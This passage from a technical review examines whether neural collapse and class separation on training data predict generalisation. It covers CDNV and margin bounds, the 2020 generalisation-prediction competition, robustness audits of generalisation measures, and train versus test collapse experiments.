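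Galanti and colleagues did prove a bound for new examples of the training classes. If $V_{\text{train}}$ is the CDNV of two classes on the training set and $V_{\text{new}}$ is their CDNV in the population, then with high probability

$$V_{\text{new}}\le(V_{\text{train}}+B)(1+A)^2.$$

$A$ and $B$ depend on how far each class's average feature vector and average squared feature length in the training data differ from their population values, relative to the distance between the class means. Perfect collapse makes $V_{\text{train}}$ zero but does not remove $A$ and $B$. If $A$ is 0.1 and $B$ is 0.05, the population CDNV can still be as high as about 0.06.

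For networks with bounded weights, $A$ and $B$ shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples per class, as long as the class means stay well apart. Galanti and colleagues therefore expect collapse to carry over to new examples when the training set is large enough, and they give a similar bound for unseen classes. However, the assumption that $A$ and $B$ are small already presupposes a good deal of generalisation. A network that has memorised random labels badly violates this assumption, since nothing makes the features of a new image lie near the training mean of its randomly assigned class.

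### Margin-based bounds

Another family of theorems starts from margins, the gaps between the correct class's score and the next highest. A training example with a large margin lies well on the right side of the decision boundary. A margin-based generalisation bound is an upper limit on the probability of error on new data. For two classes and $n$ training examples it typically has the form

$$P(\text{error})\;\lesssim\;\big(\text{share of training margins below }\gamma\big)+\frac{\mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal F)}{\gamma}+\text{a term of order }\frac{1}{\sqrt n},$$

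where $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to constant factors". Here $\gamma$ is a margin that the researcher chooses, and $\mathcal F$ is the set of functions that training could have produced. $\mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal F)$ is the Rademacher complexity of that set. To compute it, one gives each of the $n$ inputs a random sign, finds the function in $\mathcal F$ whose outputs best match the signs, and averages the quality of the match over many draws. The more easily a set of functions can fit random labels, the higher its complexity.

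Complexity matters because a flexible network can fit the training set by accident. This is less likely when the training examples lie far from the decision boundary, because a coarse approximation of the network still classifies them correctly, and there are fewer coarse functions to choose from.

The same definition shows when the bound is useless. If, for every random labelling of the inputs, $\mathcal F$ contains a function that fits it with margin $\gamma$, then $\mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal F)$ is at least $\gamma$. The middle term is then at least 1, so the bound does not rule out any error rate. Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary image networks can fit random labels. A useful bound therefore needs a restricted set of functions, such as networks with small weights, that can fit random labels only with margins smaller than $\gamma$. *Distribution of Classification Margins* found larger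 margins with true labels than with random ones, which is consistent with this requirement.

Gao, Xu and colleagues, in *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges*, used a margin bound to explain why test accuracy might keep improving after training accuracy reaches 100%. They argue that the smallest training margin grows without limit as the cross-entropy loss approaches zero. With two classes, an example with margin $m$ has a loss of $\log(1+e^{-m})$, so a loss of 0.01 requires a margin of about 4.6, and a loss of 0.0001 requires about 9.2. Their bound for many classes includes a sum of terms like $\mathfrak{R}(\mathcal F)/\gamma$ over all pairs of classes, where $\gamma$ is the margin. Once every training example is correct, the first term of the bound is zero, but the terms that contain $\gamma$ can still fall as the margins grow.

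The argument's weak point is its dependence on the scale of the scores. Multiplying the final layer's weights by ten multiplies every margin by ten without changing any prediction. The complexity also rises tenfold once $\mathcal F$ has to include the larger functions, so the ratio stays the same. The theorem of Gao and colleagues avoids this by assuming that the difference between two scores never exceeds a fixed number. That assumption also limits the margins, but the first step lets them grow forever. The explanation therefore works only for a period of training in which margins grow faster than complexity. Gao and colleagues did find growing margins in three convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but these were raw margins, which would also grow if the network only scaled up its weights. The argument also uses the unconstrained features model for the first step and assumes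 that a linear classifier can separate the training features. It is a plausible account of late improvement, but not yet a proof that it occurs in real networks.

Gao and colleagues also examined whether equally collapsed networks necessarily generalise equally well. They fixed the final layer in a simplex arrangement, so that the features would collapse onto its corners, and trained each network ten times with the same random seed, changing only which class was assigned to which corner. In another set of runs, they rotated the whole arrangement instead. Every run reached 100% training accuracy and a loss near zero, but test accuracy varied considerably. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, since moving the corners relative to the network's initial weights changes the start of training much as a new seed would. Even so, the variation is hard to reconcile with the idea that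 the final arrangement of the training features determines test accuracy.

One of their theorems suggests what is missing. It assumes that when an input changes by some amount, the features change by at most $L$ times that amount. If a training image of class $y$ has margin $\gamma$ over class $y'$, then any new image within a distance of

$$\frac{\gamma}{L\,\lVert w_y-w_{y'}\rVert}$$

also scores higher for $y$ than for $y'$. Rescaling the final layer does not change this distance, so it avoids the problem with raw margins. But $L$ describes how the network behaves between its training examples, and the training features alone don't reveal it. If two very similar images have different labels, for instance, a network can only send them to distant class means by having a large $L$. The theorem also needs a training image close to almost every image the class could contain, and the number required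 grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Gao and colleagues accept that this restricts it to low-dimensional data.

### Theories that include the inputs

Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, analysed a three-layer network in which the features are a function of the inputs. They worked in the mean-field regime, where the first layer is infinitely wide and its neurons are described by the distribution of their weights instead of individually. The second layer produces the features, and the third is the linear classifier. Training minimises the squared error plus regularisation terms, which penalise large weights among other things.

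Wu and Mondelli first proved that when the loss is small and training has almost stopped changing the first two layers, each training example's features equal a vector that depends only on its label, plus a small error. Training examples of the same class therefore have nearly identical features. They also proved that sufficiently long training reaches such a state. The proof requires the inputs to be bounded and distinct, but it doesn't require the labels to be related to the inputs. The result therefore covers random labels, which is consistent with the collapse that Zhu and colleagues saw on randomly labelled CIFAR-10.

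The bound on test error requires a stronger assumption, that a flat boundary in the *input* space separates each class from all the others, with a gap on both sides. It also uses a different training procedure, which first finds the best features for a fixed final layer and then trains all the layers together. Under these conditions, the test error is at most of order $\log n/\sqrt n$ for $n$ training examples, and the within-class share of the feature variance eventually falls below any chosen level $\delta_0$.

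Collapse and low test error occur together in this theorem, but neither is the reason for the other. The error bound comes from the complexity of the network and the gap between the classes. The collapse level enters it only through a term of order $\log(n/\delta_0)$, so requiring tighter collapse slightly weakens the guarantee. The theorem also assumes that flat boundaries separate the classes in the raw inputs. This is a strong assumption, since a linear classifier with no hidden layers could then separate them, and collections of photographs rarely satisfy it.

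Hong and Ling (2024), in *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, studied two classes that overlap. Inputs are $\mu+\sigma z$ in one class and $-\mu+\sigma z$ in the other, where $z$ is Gaussian noise in $D$ dimensions. The signal-to-noise ratio is $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sigma$. The nearest-mean calculation applies to the inputs themselves, since each mean is a distance $\lVert\mu\rVert$ from the halfway point and the standard deviation along the line between the means is $\sigma$. The lowest error any classifier can achieve is therefore 2.3% at a ratio of 2, 16% at 1 and 42% at 0.2.

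The network has one hidden layer, whose neurons output zero whenever their input is negative. It collapses if, for each class, some weight vector gives exactly 1 on every training example of that class and zero or less on every training example of the other class. With $n$ training examples per class, such weights exist with probability one whenever $D\ge2n$, at any signal-to-noise ratio, so the network can collapse even on a training set that is almost pure noise.

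To see what happens on new data, Hong and Ling considered the simplest collapsed classifier, which has one neuron for each class:

- With low noise, some collapsed classifier has an error of order $1/n^2$. The condition is that $\sigma/\lVert\mu\rVert$ is below a constant times $\sqrt{(D-n+1)/(D\log n)}$, and $D$ must also exceed $n$ by at least a multiple of $\log n$.
- With high noise and $D\ge2n\log n$, *every* collapsed classifier of this kind has a large error, which approaches 50% as the noise grows.

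Much of the error in the second case is unavoidable, because the classes overlap. Exact collapse can add to this error, because a neuron that outputs exactly 1 on every noisy example has to fit the noise as well as the signal. The low-noise result shows only that a good collapsed solution exists, and training might find a different one. The analysis also covers only the minimum of the training loss, and it penalises large features instead of large weights, which is not how most people train networks.

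Hong and Ling's simulations suggest that ordinary training does not always produce collapse on noisy data, even when the theorem allows it. They trained two-layer networks for 100,000 passes through synthetic data with $\lVert\mu\rVert=1$. At $\sigma=0.18$, the trace ratio ended below $10^{-4}$ in all but the lowest input dimension. At $\sigma$ of 0.8 or more, raising the dimension no longer lowered the ratio, even where an exactly collapsed solution existed. They suspect slow convergence or local minima. The degree of separation in training might therefore indicate something about how noisy the data are. But these simulations compare different datasets, whereas an engineer choosing a model compares different networks on the same dataset.

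### What the theorems license

Small held-out CDNV is sufficient for low error, provided that the held-out examples are numerous enough to represent the population. Applying the nearest-mean bound to every pair of classes and adding up the chances of each confusion gives, for $K$ equally common classes,

$$P(\text{error})\le4(K-1)\,\bar V,$$

where $\bar V$ is the average CDNV over all pairs in the population. This needs no assumption about the network, its training or the shape of the classes. It does require very small values. To guarantee an error below 5%, the average CDNV has to be below about 0.0014 with ten classes and 0.000013 with a thousand.

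At higher CDNV values, the formula gives no information about the error. For instance, the variance ratio of 1.9 in Kornblith and colleagues' cross-entropy networks corresponds to an average CDNV of roughly 1. The formula then gives an upper limit of about 4,000 on the probability of error, although a probability can't exceed 1. Yet a standard ResNet-50 classifies about three quarters of new ImageNet photographs correctly.

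A small training CDNV supports a conclusion about new data only with an added assumption, such as feature averages that carry over to the population, a network that is not too sensitive to its inputs, or classes with enough signal. Some assumptions are so strong that separation becomes unnecessary. *Rethinking Generalization of Classifiers in Separable Classes Scenarios and Over-Parameterized Regimes* (Martinetz, Linse and Martinetz, 2024) assumes that some of the available classifiers make no errors on any input, and its argument does not use how tightly the features of each class cluster. Among the classifiers that fit $n$ training examples perfectly, the average share with a true error of at least $\varepsilon$ is then at most $Re^{-\varepsilon n}$, where $R$ is the number of imperfect classifiers available for each perfect one. If training is equally likely to end at any classifier that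 fits the data, this also bounds the probability of ending at one with such an error, and the bound shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. In a two-dimensional example, the bound required 60 training points to guarantee at most a one-in-four chance of a true error above 10%, but about 8 were enough in 10,000 simulated runs.

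## Comparisons across many trained networks

Without further assumptions, no theorem guarantees that classes separated on the training data will also be separated on new data, but researchers can test whether training separation predicts generalisation in practice. They train many networks on the same data with different settings, compute a measure from the training examples alone, and check whether it ranks the networks by generalisation gap, using test labels only for this last step. Most of the large comparisons cover other measures, such as margins or the size of the weights, but the problems they revealed also apply to class separation.

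### Margins as predictors

Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) built an early predictor of this kind in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*. They defined the margin as how far a training example's activations at some layer would have to move before the correct class tied with its closest competitor. The boundary between the two classes is usually curved, so they approximated this distance by dividing the difference between the two scores by the length of that difference's gradient. They then divided the result by the square root of the total variance of the layer's activations. Without this step, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's could change the margins without changing the predictions. The normalised margin is closely related to class separation because it compares an example's distance from a rival class with the overall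 spread of the features.

Jiang and colleagues summarised the margins at the input and three hidden layers with five numbers per layer, such as the median and the quartiles. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the gap between training and test accuracy from the logarithms of these 20 numbers. In each test, they fitted the formula on 90% of the networks and predicted the gaps of the rest. The predictions correlated very strongly with the true gaps on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In one example, three networks with training accuracy near 100% had test accuracies of 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1%, and the networks with higher test accuracy had larger hidden-layer margins. This comparison is easy, however, because the weakest network was trained on data with 20% wrong labels.

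Margins from a single layer were not enough. Neural collapse suggests why the penultimate layer, in particular, could fail. Suppose a network has collapsed completely, with $K$ centred class means of length $r$. Every training example then sits on its class mean, and the total variance is $r^2$. The distance between two means is $r\sqrt{2K/(K-1)}$, and the boundary lies halfway, so every normalised margin equals

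$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{2(K-1)}}.$$

With ten classes, this is about 0.75 for every example in every collapsed network, whatever its test accuracy. Any information about generalisation would have to come from earlier layers.

An engineer with no test data could not fit the 20 coefficients, because fitting them requires a pool of networks with known generalisation gaps. The networks in the 2018 study were also all of similar depth, and some fitted their training data much better than others. The same four researchers, together with Behnam Neyshabur, addressed these weaknesses in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*.

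### Controlling for hyperparameters

For that study, Jiang and colleagues chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. Repeated runs and a further set of networks trained on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) brought the total above 10,000. They stopped training each network when its cross-entropy reached 0.01. If they had trained every network for the same number of passes through the data, some would have fitted the training set better than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the generalisation gap. Small differences in loss remained, and the τ between loss and the gap was 0.149.

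Of the roughly 40 measures in the study, the closest to class separation was the output margin, the score difference that 90% of the training examples exceed. Its reciprocal had an overall rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.124 with the generalisation gap, so networks with larger margins generalised slightly better. The correlation was much stronger among networks that differed only in depth (τ = 0.758), but it reversed among networks that differed only in dropout (τ = −0.593). An engineer who used the margin to choose a dropout rate would usually have picked the worse network. One sharpness measure correlated much more strongly with the gap overall (τ = 0.484).

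Because a hyperparameter can affect both the measure and the gap, Jiang and colleagues also used a stricter score, conditional mutual information. The calculation has four steps:

1. For every pair of networks, record which has the higher value of the measure and which has the larger gap.
2. Compute the mutual information between these two records, which is how much the first reduces uncertainty about the second. Divide it by the total uncertainty about the second, so that the result lies between 0 and 1.
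3. Choose one or two hyperparameters, sort the networks into groups that share the same values of them, and repeat the calculation using only pairs within a group.
4. Take the lowest result over all such choices, including the choice of no hyperparameters.

With the third step, a measure that depends only on depth scores zero because it cannot rank networks of equal depth. The control is incomplete because it fixes only two hyperparameters, so a measure that merely reflected three at once could still score above zero.

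The 2020 competition adopted this score and multiplied it by 100. The resulting numbers look low to anyone used to correlations. If a measure ranks the same share of pairs correctly in every group, the score follows from that share:

| Pairs ranked correctly | Kendall's τ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 53.1 |
| 100% | 1 | 100 |

The score ignores direction, so a measure that ranks 75% of pairs in the wrong order also gets 18.9. Jiang and colleagues scored the true generalisation gap after adding random noise to it. The gap scored 16.4 with noise of two percentage points and 5.0 with noise of five. Their strong sharpness measure scored 5.4 and the output margin 0.5. These values depend on how much the networks' gaps differ, so they are only a rough guide to other collections of networks.

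### The 2020 competition

The competition directly tested class separation, because the winning entry used it. The organisers, Jiang and colleagues, trained convolutional networks without skip connections until training accuracy was close to 100% or the loss reached a fixed value. Entrants received two sets of networks, trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, to develop their code. Two more sets were used for a public leaderboard. Four sets that entrants never saw decided the result, and each team could submit only once for them. Training accuracies were nearly equal, so, as *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* notes, ranking networks by generalisation gap amounted to ranking them by test accuracy.

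Natekar and Sharma computed the Davies-Bouldin index, which compares the scatter within classes with the distance between class means, on training features. The result depended heavily on the layer. Their generic version used the first layer, which they considered the most comparable across networks of different designs, and a specialised version used the third layer from the end. They avoided the penultimate layer because its features may look consistent regardless of how well the network generalises. The calculation for collapsed margins supports this concern.

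They paired the index with a test they called label-wise mixup, which averages two training images of the same class, pixel by pixel, and checks whether the network still recognises the class. The more errors it makes on these blends, the larger the predicted gap. The winning measure is the product of this error rate and the index. On the two development sets the scores were:

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
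|---|---|---|
| Davies-Bouldin index, generic | 1.76 | 7.98 |
| Davies-Bouldin index, specialised | 25.22 | 22.19 |
| Label-wise mixup | 0.00 | 22.75 |
| Index × mixup | 0.00 | 32.05 |
| Normalised margins | 1.87 | 39.95 |
| Sharpness | 1.77 | 15.85 |

The generic index on CIFAR-10 corresponds to ranking about 58% of pairs correctly, which is little better than guessing. The specialised index corresponds to nearly 80%, which is accurate enough to be useful. However, Natekar and Sharma found the best layers using networks whose generalisation gaps they already knew, and trying many layers and reporting the best gives a higher score even if the layers differ only by luck. An engineer without test data can't choose a layer this way and would need one that works on every task. These two results can't establish that such a layer exists.

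The final tasks provide a cleaner test, since the entrants could not tune their code on them. Natekar and Sharma reported three entries:

| Measure | Oxford Flowers | Oxford Pets | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index × mixup | 43.99 | 12.59 | 9.24 | 25.86 |
| Margins on blended images | 11.46 | 21.98 | 1.48 | 20.78 |
| Margins on altered images | 8.67 | 11.97 | 1.28 | 15.25 |

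The winner's scores correspond to ranking between about 68% and 87% of pairs correctly. Training data can therefore contain information about the gap even after fixing any two hyperparameters. It is unclear how much of this information came from class separation, because Natekar and Sharma did not report the index alone on these tasks. On SVHN the product scored higher than either of its parts, so the index probably contributed something there. But mixup tests how the network behaves on inputs between the training examples, and under the theory discussed earlier, the training features alone do not determine this behaviour.

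The product scored 0.00 on the first set of CIFAR-10 networks and 25.86 on the second, which had a different architecture and trained on randomly flipped and cropped versions of the same photographs. A measure that works for one family of networks can therefore fail for another, even on the same dataset.

Later work on the competition's networks predicted generalisation from accuracy on a synthetic test set, without examining their features. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) calls this accuracy "very predictive". This may be the better tool for an engineer who can generate realistic labelled images, although it doesn't explain why one network generalises better than another.

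### Failures that averages hide

The competition ranked entries by their average over tasks. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that averages are the wrong summary. Suppose a measure always ranks the better network higher in nine kinds of comparison and always ranks it lower in the tenth. Its average success rate is 90%, but an engineer who faces the tenth kind would do better choosing at random. If the measure is based on a theory of why networks generalise, the tenth case refutes the theory, at least for that kind of comparison.

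To find such cases, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with various widths, depths, learning rates and training-set sizes. Each comparison was between two settings that differed in one respect, such as three layers against four, with ten networks per setting, giving 100 pairs. They discarded comparisons in which the difference in the gap was too small to distinguish from noise, because even a perfect measure would have appeared to fail on these half the time. Only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons between networks of different widths remained.

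Across 1.6 million pairs, each of the 24 measures had at least one comparison in which it ranked every pair the wrong way round. The effect of depth was especially hard to predict, and on CIFAR-10 no measure did much better than chance even on average. However, most measures predicted the effect of a larger training set. Dziugaite and colleagues adapted the 24 measures from those in *Fantastic Generalization Measures*, so their result does not cover the Davies-Bouldin index or the CDNV. The winning entry's scores ranged from 0.00 to 43.99, so there is little reason to expect those measures to do better in the worst case.

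A measure can be useful without working everywhere. For example, theory bounds the error of a linear classifier that maximises its margin using the length of its weight vector, and that length can predict error well among classifiers trained this way. But doubling the weight vector after training changes the length without changing any predictions. The length is a by-product of how the training procedure handled the data, so it is informative only while the procedure stays the same. Class separation could be a similar by-product, in which case it might rank networks by how well they generalise when they share a training recipe, but not when their recipes differ.

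A more recent audit found that small changes in training settings can greatly change a measure's value. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST and tracked the path norm, which measures the size of the weights along all paths from input to output. For small training sets, it was around 100,000 with one optimisation method and near 0.1 with another, Adam. Cutting Adam's learning rate tenfold raised it above 100,000. The test error hardly changed across these settings. Zhang and Louis propose that anyone who introduces a new measure should report how it responds to such changes, whether it ranks datasets by difficulty, and whether it levels off once the network fits its training set.

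Zhang and Louis audited norms, margins and related bounds rather than class separation. One of the problems they describe would not affect the usual separation ratios, because multiplying all features by a constant leaves the ratios unchanged. The requirement that a measure settle down is harder to meet. In a network that approaches neural collapse, the trace ratio keeps falling towards zero long after the last training error has disappeared, so it can meet this requirement only if generalisation keeps improving at the same time.

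### Language models

The largest comparison that measured neural collapse directly used language models. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the preceding text, so it is a classifier in which each token is a class and the features represent the preceding text. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) studied 230 language models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, all trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by larger language models. The models differed in width, depth, weight decay and number of passes through the data (one, three or ten).

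Complete collapse is impossible here. There are 29,233 classes but at most 1,024 features, too few for a simplex arrangement. The classes also overlap. More than half of the stories open with "Once upon a time", and about three quarters of these continue with a comma. The model must give identical openings identical features, even though the next token differs. Wu and Papyan therefore asked how far each model had moved towards collapse. For the spread within classes, they averaged over all pairs of tokens a modified CDNV:

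$$\frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_{c'}^2}{2\lVert\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\rVert^4},$$

where $\sigma_c^2$ is the within-class variance of token $c$. The ordinary CDNV has the second power of the distance. The fourth power gives more weight to pairs of tokens that lie close together, which are the ones a model is likely to confuse.

As models grew and trained for longer, the spread within classes shrank, the class means became more evenly distributed, and the nearest class mean agreed more often with the model's prediction. Performance on held-out text also improved. This correlation proves little by itself, because larger models with more training predict better for many reasons, and any quantity that changes steadily with size would also correlate with performance.

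Wu and Papyan therefore fixed the architecture and training settings and varied only the random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the order of the data. The correlations persisted. They conclude that collapse is "not simply a side-effect of training" and may itself contribute to generalisation, though in their summary they claim only "some relationship" independent of scale. Their control is stronger than the competition's because it fixes every hyperparameter at once, but it still does not show whether separation improves prediction or whether some seeds happen to improve both.

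The study's modified CDNV depends on the scale of the features, which limits what the results show about whether class separation indicates generalisation. Doubling every feature multiplies the variances by 4 and the fourth power of the distance by 16, so the measure falls to a quarter of its value although the classes are no better separated. If larger models have feature vectors with larger norms, this could explain part of the trend with model size. This problem affects the seed experiment less, because models of identical design probably have feature vectors with similar norms.

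The other limit is that Wu and Papyan measured separation on the training text, which their models had far less chance to memorise than an image network that makes hundreds of passes over 50,000 photographs. The text contains about 470 million tokens, more than twice as many as the largest model has parameters, and the models trained on each story only one to ten times. Their features are probably similar on training text and new text, so separation measured on the training text may act much like separation measured on held-out text. Wu and Papyan also trained the models for a set number of passes rather than to a set loss. A model that fits the training text better should both separate the tokens better and predict new text better. The results therefore support a link between separation and overall predictive performance, but they do not show that separation can detect overfitting among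 networks with perfect training scores.

### From networks to classes

Classes within one network can be compared in the same way as networks. If tightness made classification accurate, tighter classes should have fewer errors. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* tested this on the 1,000 ImageNet classes with features from DINOv3, a large vision model trained without labels. Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky classified each image by comparing its features with the direction of every class mean. They defined a class's radius as the square root of its within-class variance, divided by the length of its mean.

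Accuracy fell as the radius grew, but classes of almost equal radius differed widely in accuracy. The 89 classes with radii between 1.2 and 1.3 averaged 90.4% accuracy, ranging from 61.8% to 99.6%. If each class were spread equally in all directions, accuracies at a given radius should in theory vary by only one to three percentage points.

Accuracy depends on the directions in which each class spreads, which the CDNV does not measure. For each class, Avidan and colleagues randomly rotated the examples' deviations from the class mean. This changed the directions of spread but not the class's mean or total variance. The CDNV depends only on those two quantities, so it did not change, but overall accuracy rose from 85.5% to 100%. All the errors had come from spread in the direction of other class means. In 70 classes, the examples varied more along some other class's mean than along their own.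 Accuracy averaged 60.1% in these classes and 87.4% in the other 930.

The finding also holds for comparisons between models. Within model families, the larger models were more accurate but did not have the smallest within-class variance. More specific properties improved with size, such as how much each class spreads towards its strongest rivals. The radius and the accuracy in this work come from the same labelled images, except that the tested image is left out of its class mean. Total spread was therefore an incomplete guide to accuracy even when labels were available.

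A measure can also be related to generalisation across networks but have almost no relation to it across classes. One example is intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud of points locally. It measures how compact the features are, not how well the classes separate, but the same reasoning applies to both. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) describes earlier work by Ansuini and colleagues that found a strong association across networks between the intrinsic dimension of the last hidden layer and test accuracy. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) also found that models with lower intrinsic dimension were more accurate on ImageNet.

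Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, a thesis dating from 2022, asked whether the relation also holds across the classes of a single network. He used a ResNet152's output scores to estimate the intrinsic dimension of each of the 895 ImageNet classes with 1,300 training images. The estimates ranged from 13 to 29, but their correlation with class accuracy was very small. One possible reason is that classes differ in difficulty. If a class resembles many others, the network can often misclassify its images even when its features are compact. When networks are compared on the same 1,000 classes, these resemblances are the same for all of them.

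Doimo had to use training accuracy because the ImageNet validation set has only 50 images per class. The relation might be stronger for accuracy on new images. The dimension estimates are also uncertain because they rely on distances between nearest neighbours. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation* warns that these distances can change when a network stretches its features, even if the true dimension does not rise.

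## Training data against held-out data, within single training runs

Class separation on the training set usually keeps increasing throughout training, even after the network has stopped making errors on that set. If this late increase reflected better learning, test accuracy should rise with it, and an engineer could use training separation to decide when to stop. Researchers test this by measuring separation and accuracy repeatedly during the same run.

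### Test accuracy after training error reaches zero

In the study that introduced neural collapse, Papyan and colleagues used three standard convolutional designs: VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. Training lasted for 300 passes through ImageNet, or 350 passes through one of six smaller datasets. For each dataset and design, they compared test accuracy when training error first reached zero with test accuracy at the end of the run. The changes, in percentage points, were:

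| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | +0.16 | +0.39 | +0.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | +0.39 | +0.35 | +0.17 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | +0.71 | +1.06 | +0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | +0.80 | +0.72 | +0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | +0.82 | +0.02 | −0.63 |
| STL-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | +2.85 | +0.25 | +3.02 |
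| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | +2.86 | −0.96 | −2.66 |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 networks, with a median change of 0.35 points and a mean of 0.50. The trace ratio of the training features kept falling over the same period. Papyan and colleagues hypothesised that the benefits of fitting the training data perfectly are "directly related to Neural Collapse".

They also gave a theoretical reason to expect a benefit. Suppose an input from class $c$ has the features $\mu_c+\sigma z$, where $z$ is Gaussian noise with the same variance in every direction, and no class mean is longer than 1. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the error of the best linear classifier falls roughly like $e^{-\beta/\sigma^2}$, where $\beta$ depends on how the means are arranged. Papyan and colleagues proved that the simplex arrangement gives the largest possible value,

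$$\beta=\frac{K}{4(K-1)}.$$

This value follows from the distance between each mean and the boundary. For means of length 1, that distance is $t=\sqrt{K/(2(K-1))}$, which is also the normalised margin of a collapsed network. Gaussian noise exceeds $t$ in a given direction with a probability of roughly $e^{-t^2/(2\sigma^2)}$, and $t^2/2$ is $\beta$.

The simplex arrangement is therefore the best one if the features of new inputs scatter slightly and evenly around the class means. But generalisation depends on whether the features of new images do stay close to the training means, and the theorem assumes this.

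The accuracy gains are weak evidence for the hypothesis. Some are tiny, such as the DenseNet's gain of 0.05 points on CIFAR-10, which amounts to five of the 10,000 test images. Choosing the learning rate by *final* test accuracy also makes gains more likely, because it tends to select runs that improved late. The training schedule cut the learning rate tenfold twice during each run. Such cuts often raise test accuracy by themselves, so any cut after training error reached zero could explain part of a gain.

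A more basic problem with using training separation to decide when to stop training is that it keeps increasing, so it never indicates a stopping point. Training for as long as possible was the right choice for 18 of the 21 networks, but an engineer could have done that without measuring separation. It was the wrong choice for two of the three ImageNet networks, and it made the DenseNet's result 2.66 points worse.

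### Train collapse and two kinds of test collapse

To make clear which data a claim about collapse refers to, Hui and colleagues proposed three definitions, each of which describes where the features end up if training continues forever:

- **Train collapse:** the features of all training examples in a class converge to a single point, and each class has a different point.
- **Weak test collapse:** the features of every new input converge to one of $K$ points, though possibly the wrong one.
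- **Strong test collapse:** the features of every new input converge to the point that belongs to its most probable class.

Hui and colleagues require both kinds of test collapse to hold for training sets of every size, because learning is only difficult when data are limited, and a definition that let the training set grow without limit would hide that difficulty. Galanti and colleagues' bound on new examples becomes tight only with many examples per class, so it doesn't establish test collapse in this sense.

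Strong test collapse would guarantee the lowest possible test error, but it is unattainable. For example, a network trained on ten images would have to classify all new images as well as any classifier could. Weak test collapse is also unlikely in an ordinary network, because the network would have to map a continuous range of inputs to exactly $K$ points.

A network can generalise well without either train collapse or weak test collapse. Two networks can draw the same decision boundaries even if only one has collapsed features. Hui and colleagues also point out that networks trained on each example at most once do not fit the training set closely enough to collapse, yet can match the test accuracy of networks that fit it perfectly. Developers often train large models on internet text this way.

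Neither kind of collapse guarantees good generalisation. A network that has memorised its training images could send each of them to the point for its class, and any other image to one of the $K$ points at random. It would have complete train collapse and complete weak test collapse, but with ten classes its test accuracy would be 10%.

Hui and colleagues describe another construction that starts from an ordinary trained network. Extra layers convert the network's decision into a vector with a 1 in the position of the chosen class and 0 everywhere else, and these vectors become the new features. The predictions stay the same, but the features now take only $K$ values, one per class. If the original network classified every training image correctly, the new one has complete train collapse, and its class means form a perfect simplex arrangement. The construction could therefore give every such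 network the best possible training-separation score without changing its test accuracy.

### Variance on training and test images

These constructions show that such networks can exist, but ordinary training might never produce them. Hui and colleagues therefore measured collapse in standard networks. They trained three architectures on each of five datasets (those in the table above except CIFAR-100 and ImageNet) for 80,000 optimisation steps, until the networks made no training errors and the loss was close to zero. They then divided the total within-class variance by the total between-class variance, once using training images and training class means, and once using test images and test class means.

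The training ratio fell towards zero in most cases, although it stayed noticeably above zero in some, such as VGG on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. The test ratio stayed well above zero in every case.

They also tested for weak collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They grouped the test features into ten clusters without using the labels, then measured the distance from each feature vector to the nearest cluster centre. If every test image had landed exactly on some class's point, even the wrong one, these distances would have shrunk to zero. They were smaller than the distances to the correct class means but did not vanish, so the test features still varied around the cluster centres.

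### More data, less training separation

In the experiments so far, test accuracy mostly rose with training separation or did not change. Hui and colleagues also found a case in which training separation fell as test accuracy improved. They trained a ResNet-18 on 12,500, 25,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and stopped each run when the training loss reached $10^{-6}$. With more training images, test variance fell and test accuracy improved, but training variance rose. A VGG network trained on subsets of Fashion-MNIST behaved the same way.

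Training separation would therefore have ranked these networks in the wrong order. All of them stopped at the same training loss, so differences in fit can't easily explain this. Small-sample bias can't explain it either, because even the smallest CIFAR-10 subset had about 1,250 images per class. By contrast, most measures in the comparisons by Dziugaite and colleagues predicted the benefit of a larger training set.

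An engineer choosing between these networks would rarely be misled in this way, because they would know which had more training data. The result matters more as evidence against the idea that tight training classes are what makes a network generalise, since the networks with the tightest training classes were the worst on new images.

Hui and colleagues trained their networks for a finite time, and they expect the training variance to reach zero for every sample size if training continued forever. Training separation would then be the same for all the networks, so it couldn't rank them at all, even backwards. Hui and colleagues also warn against reading the test result as evidence that test collapse causes good generalisation. The test variance shrank but did not collapse, and some reduction is almost unavoidable when test error falls.

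### What collapse does to finer distinctions

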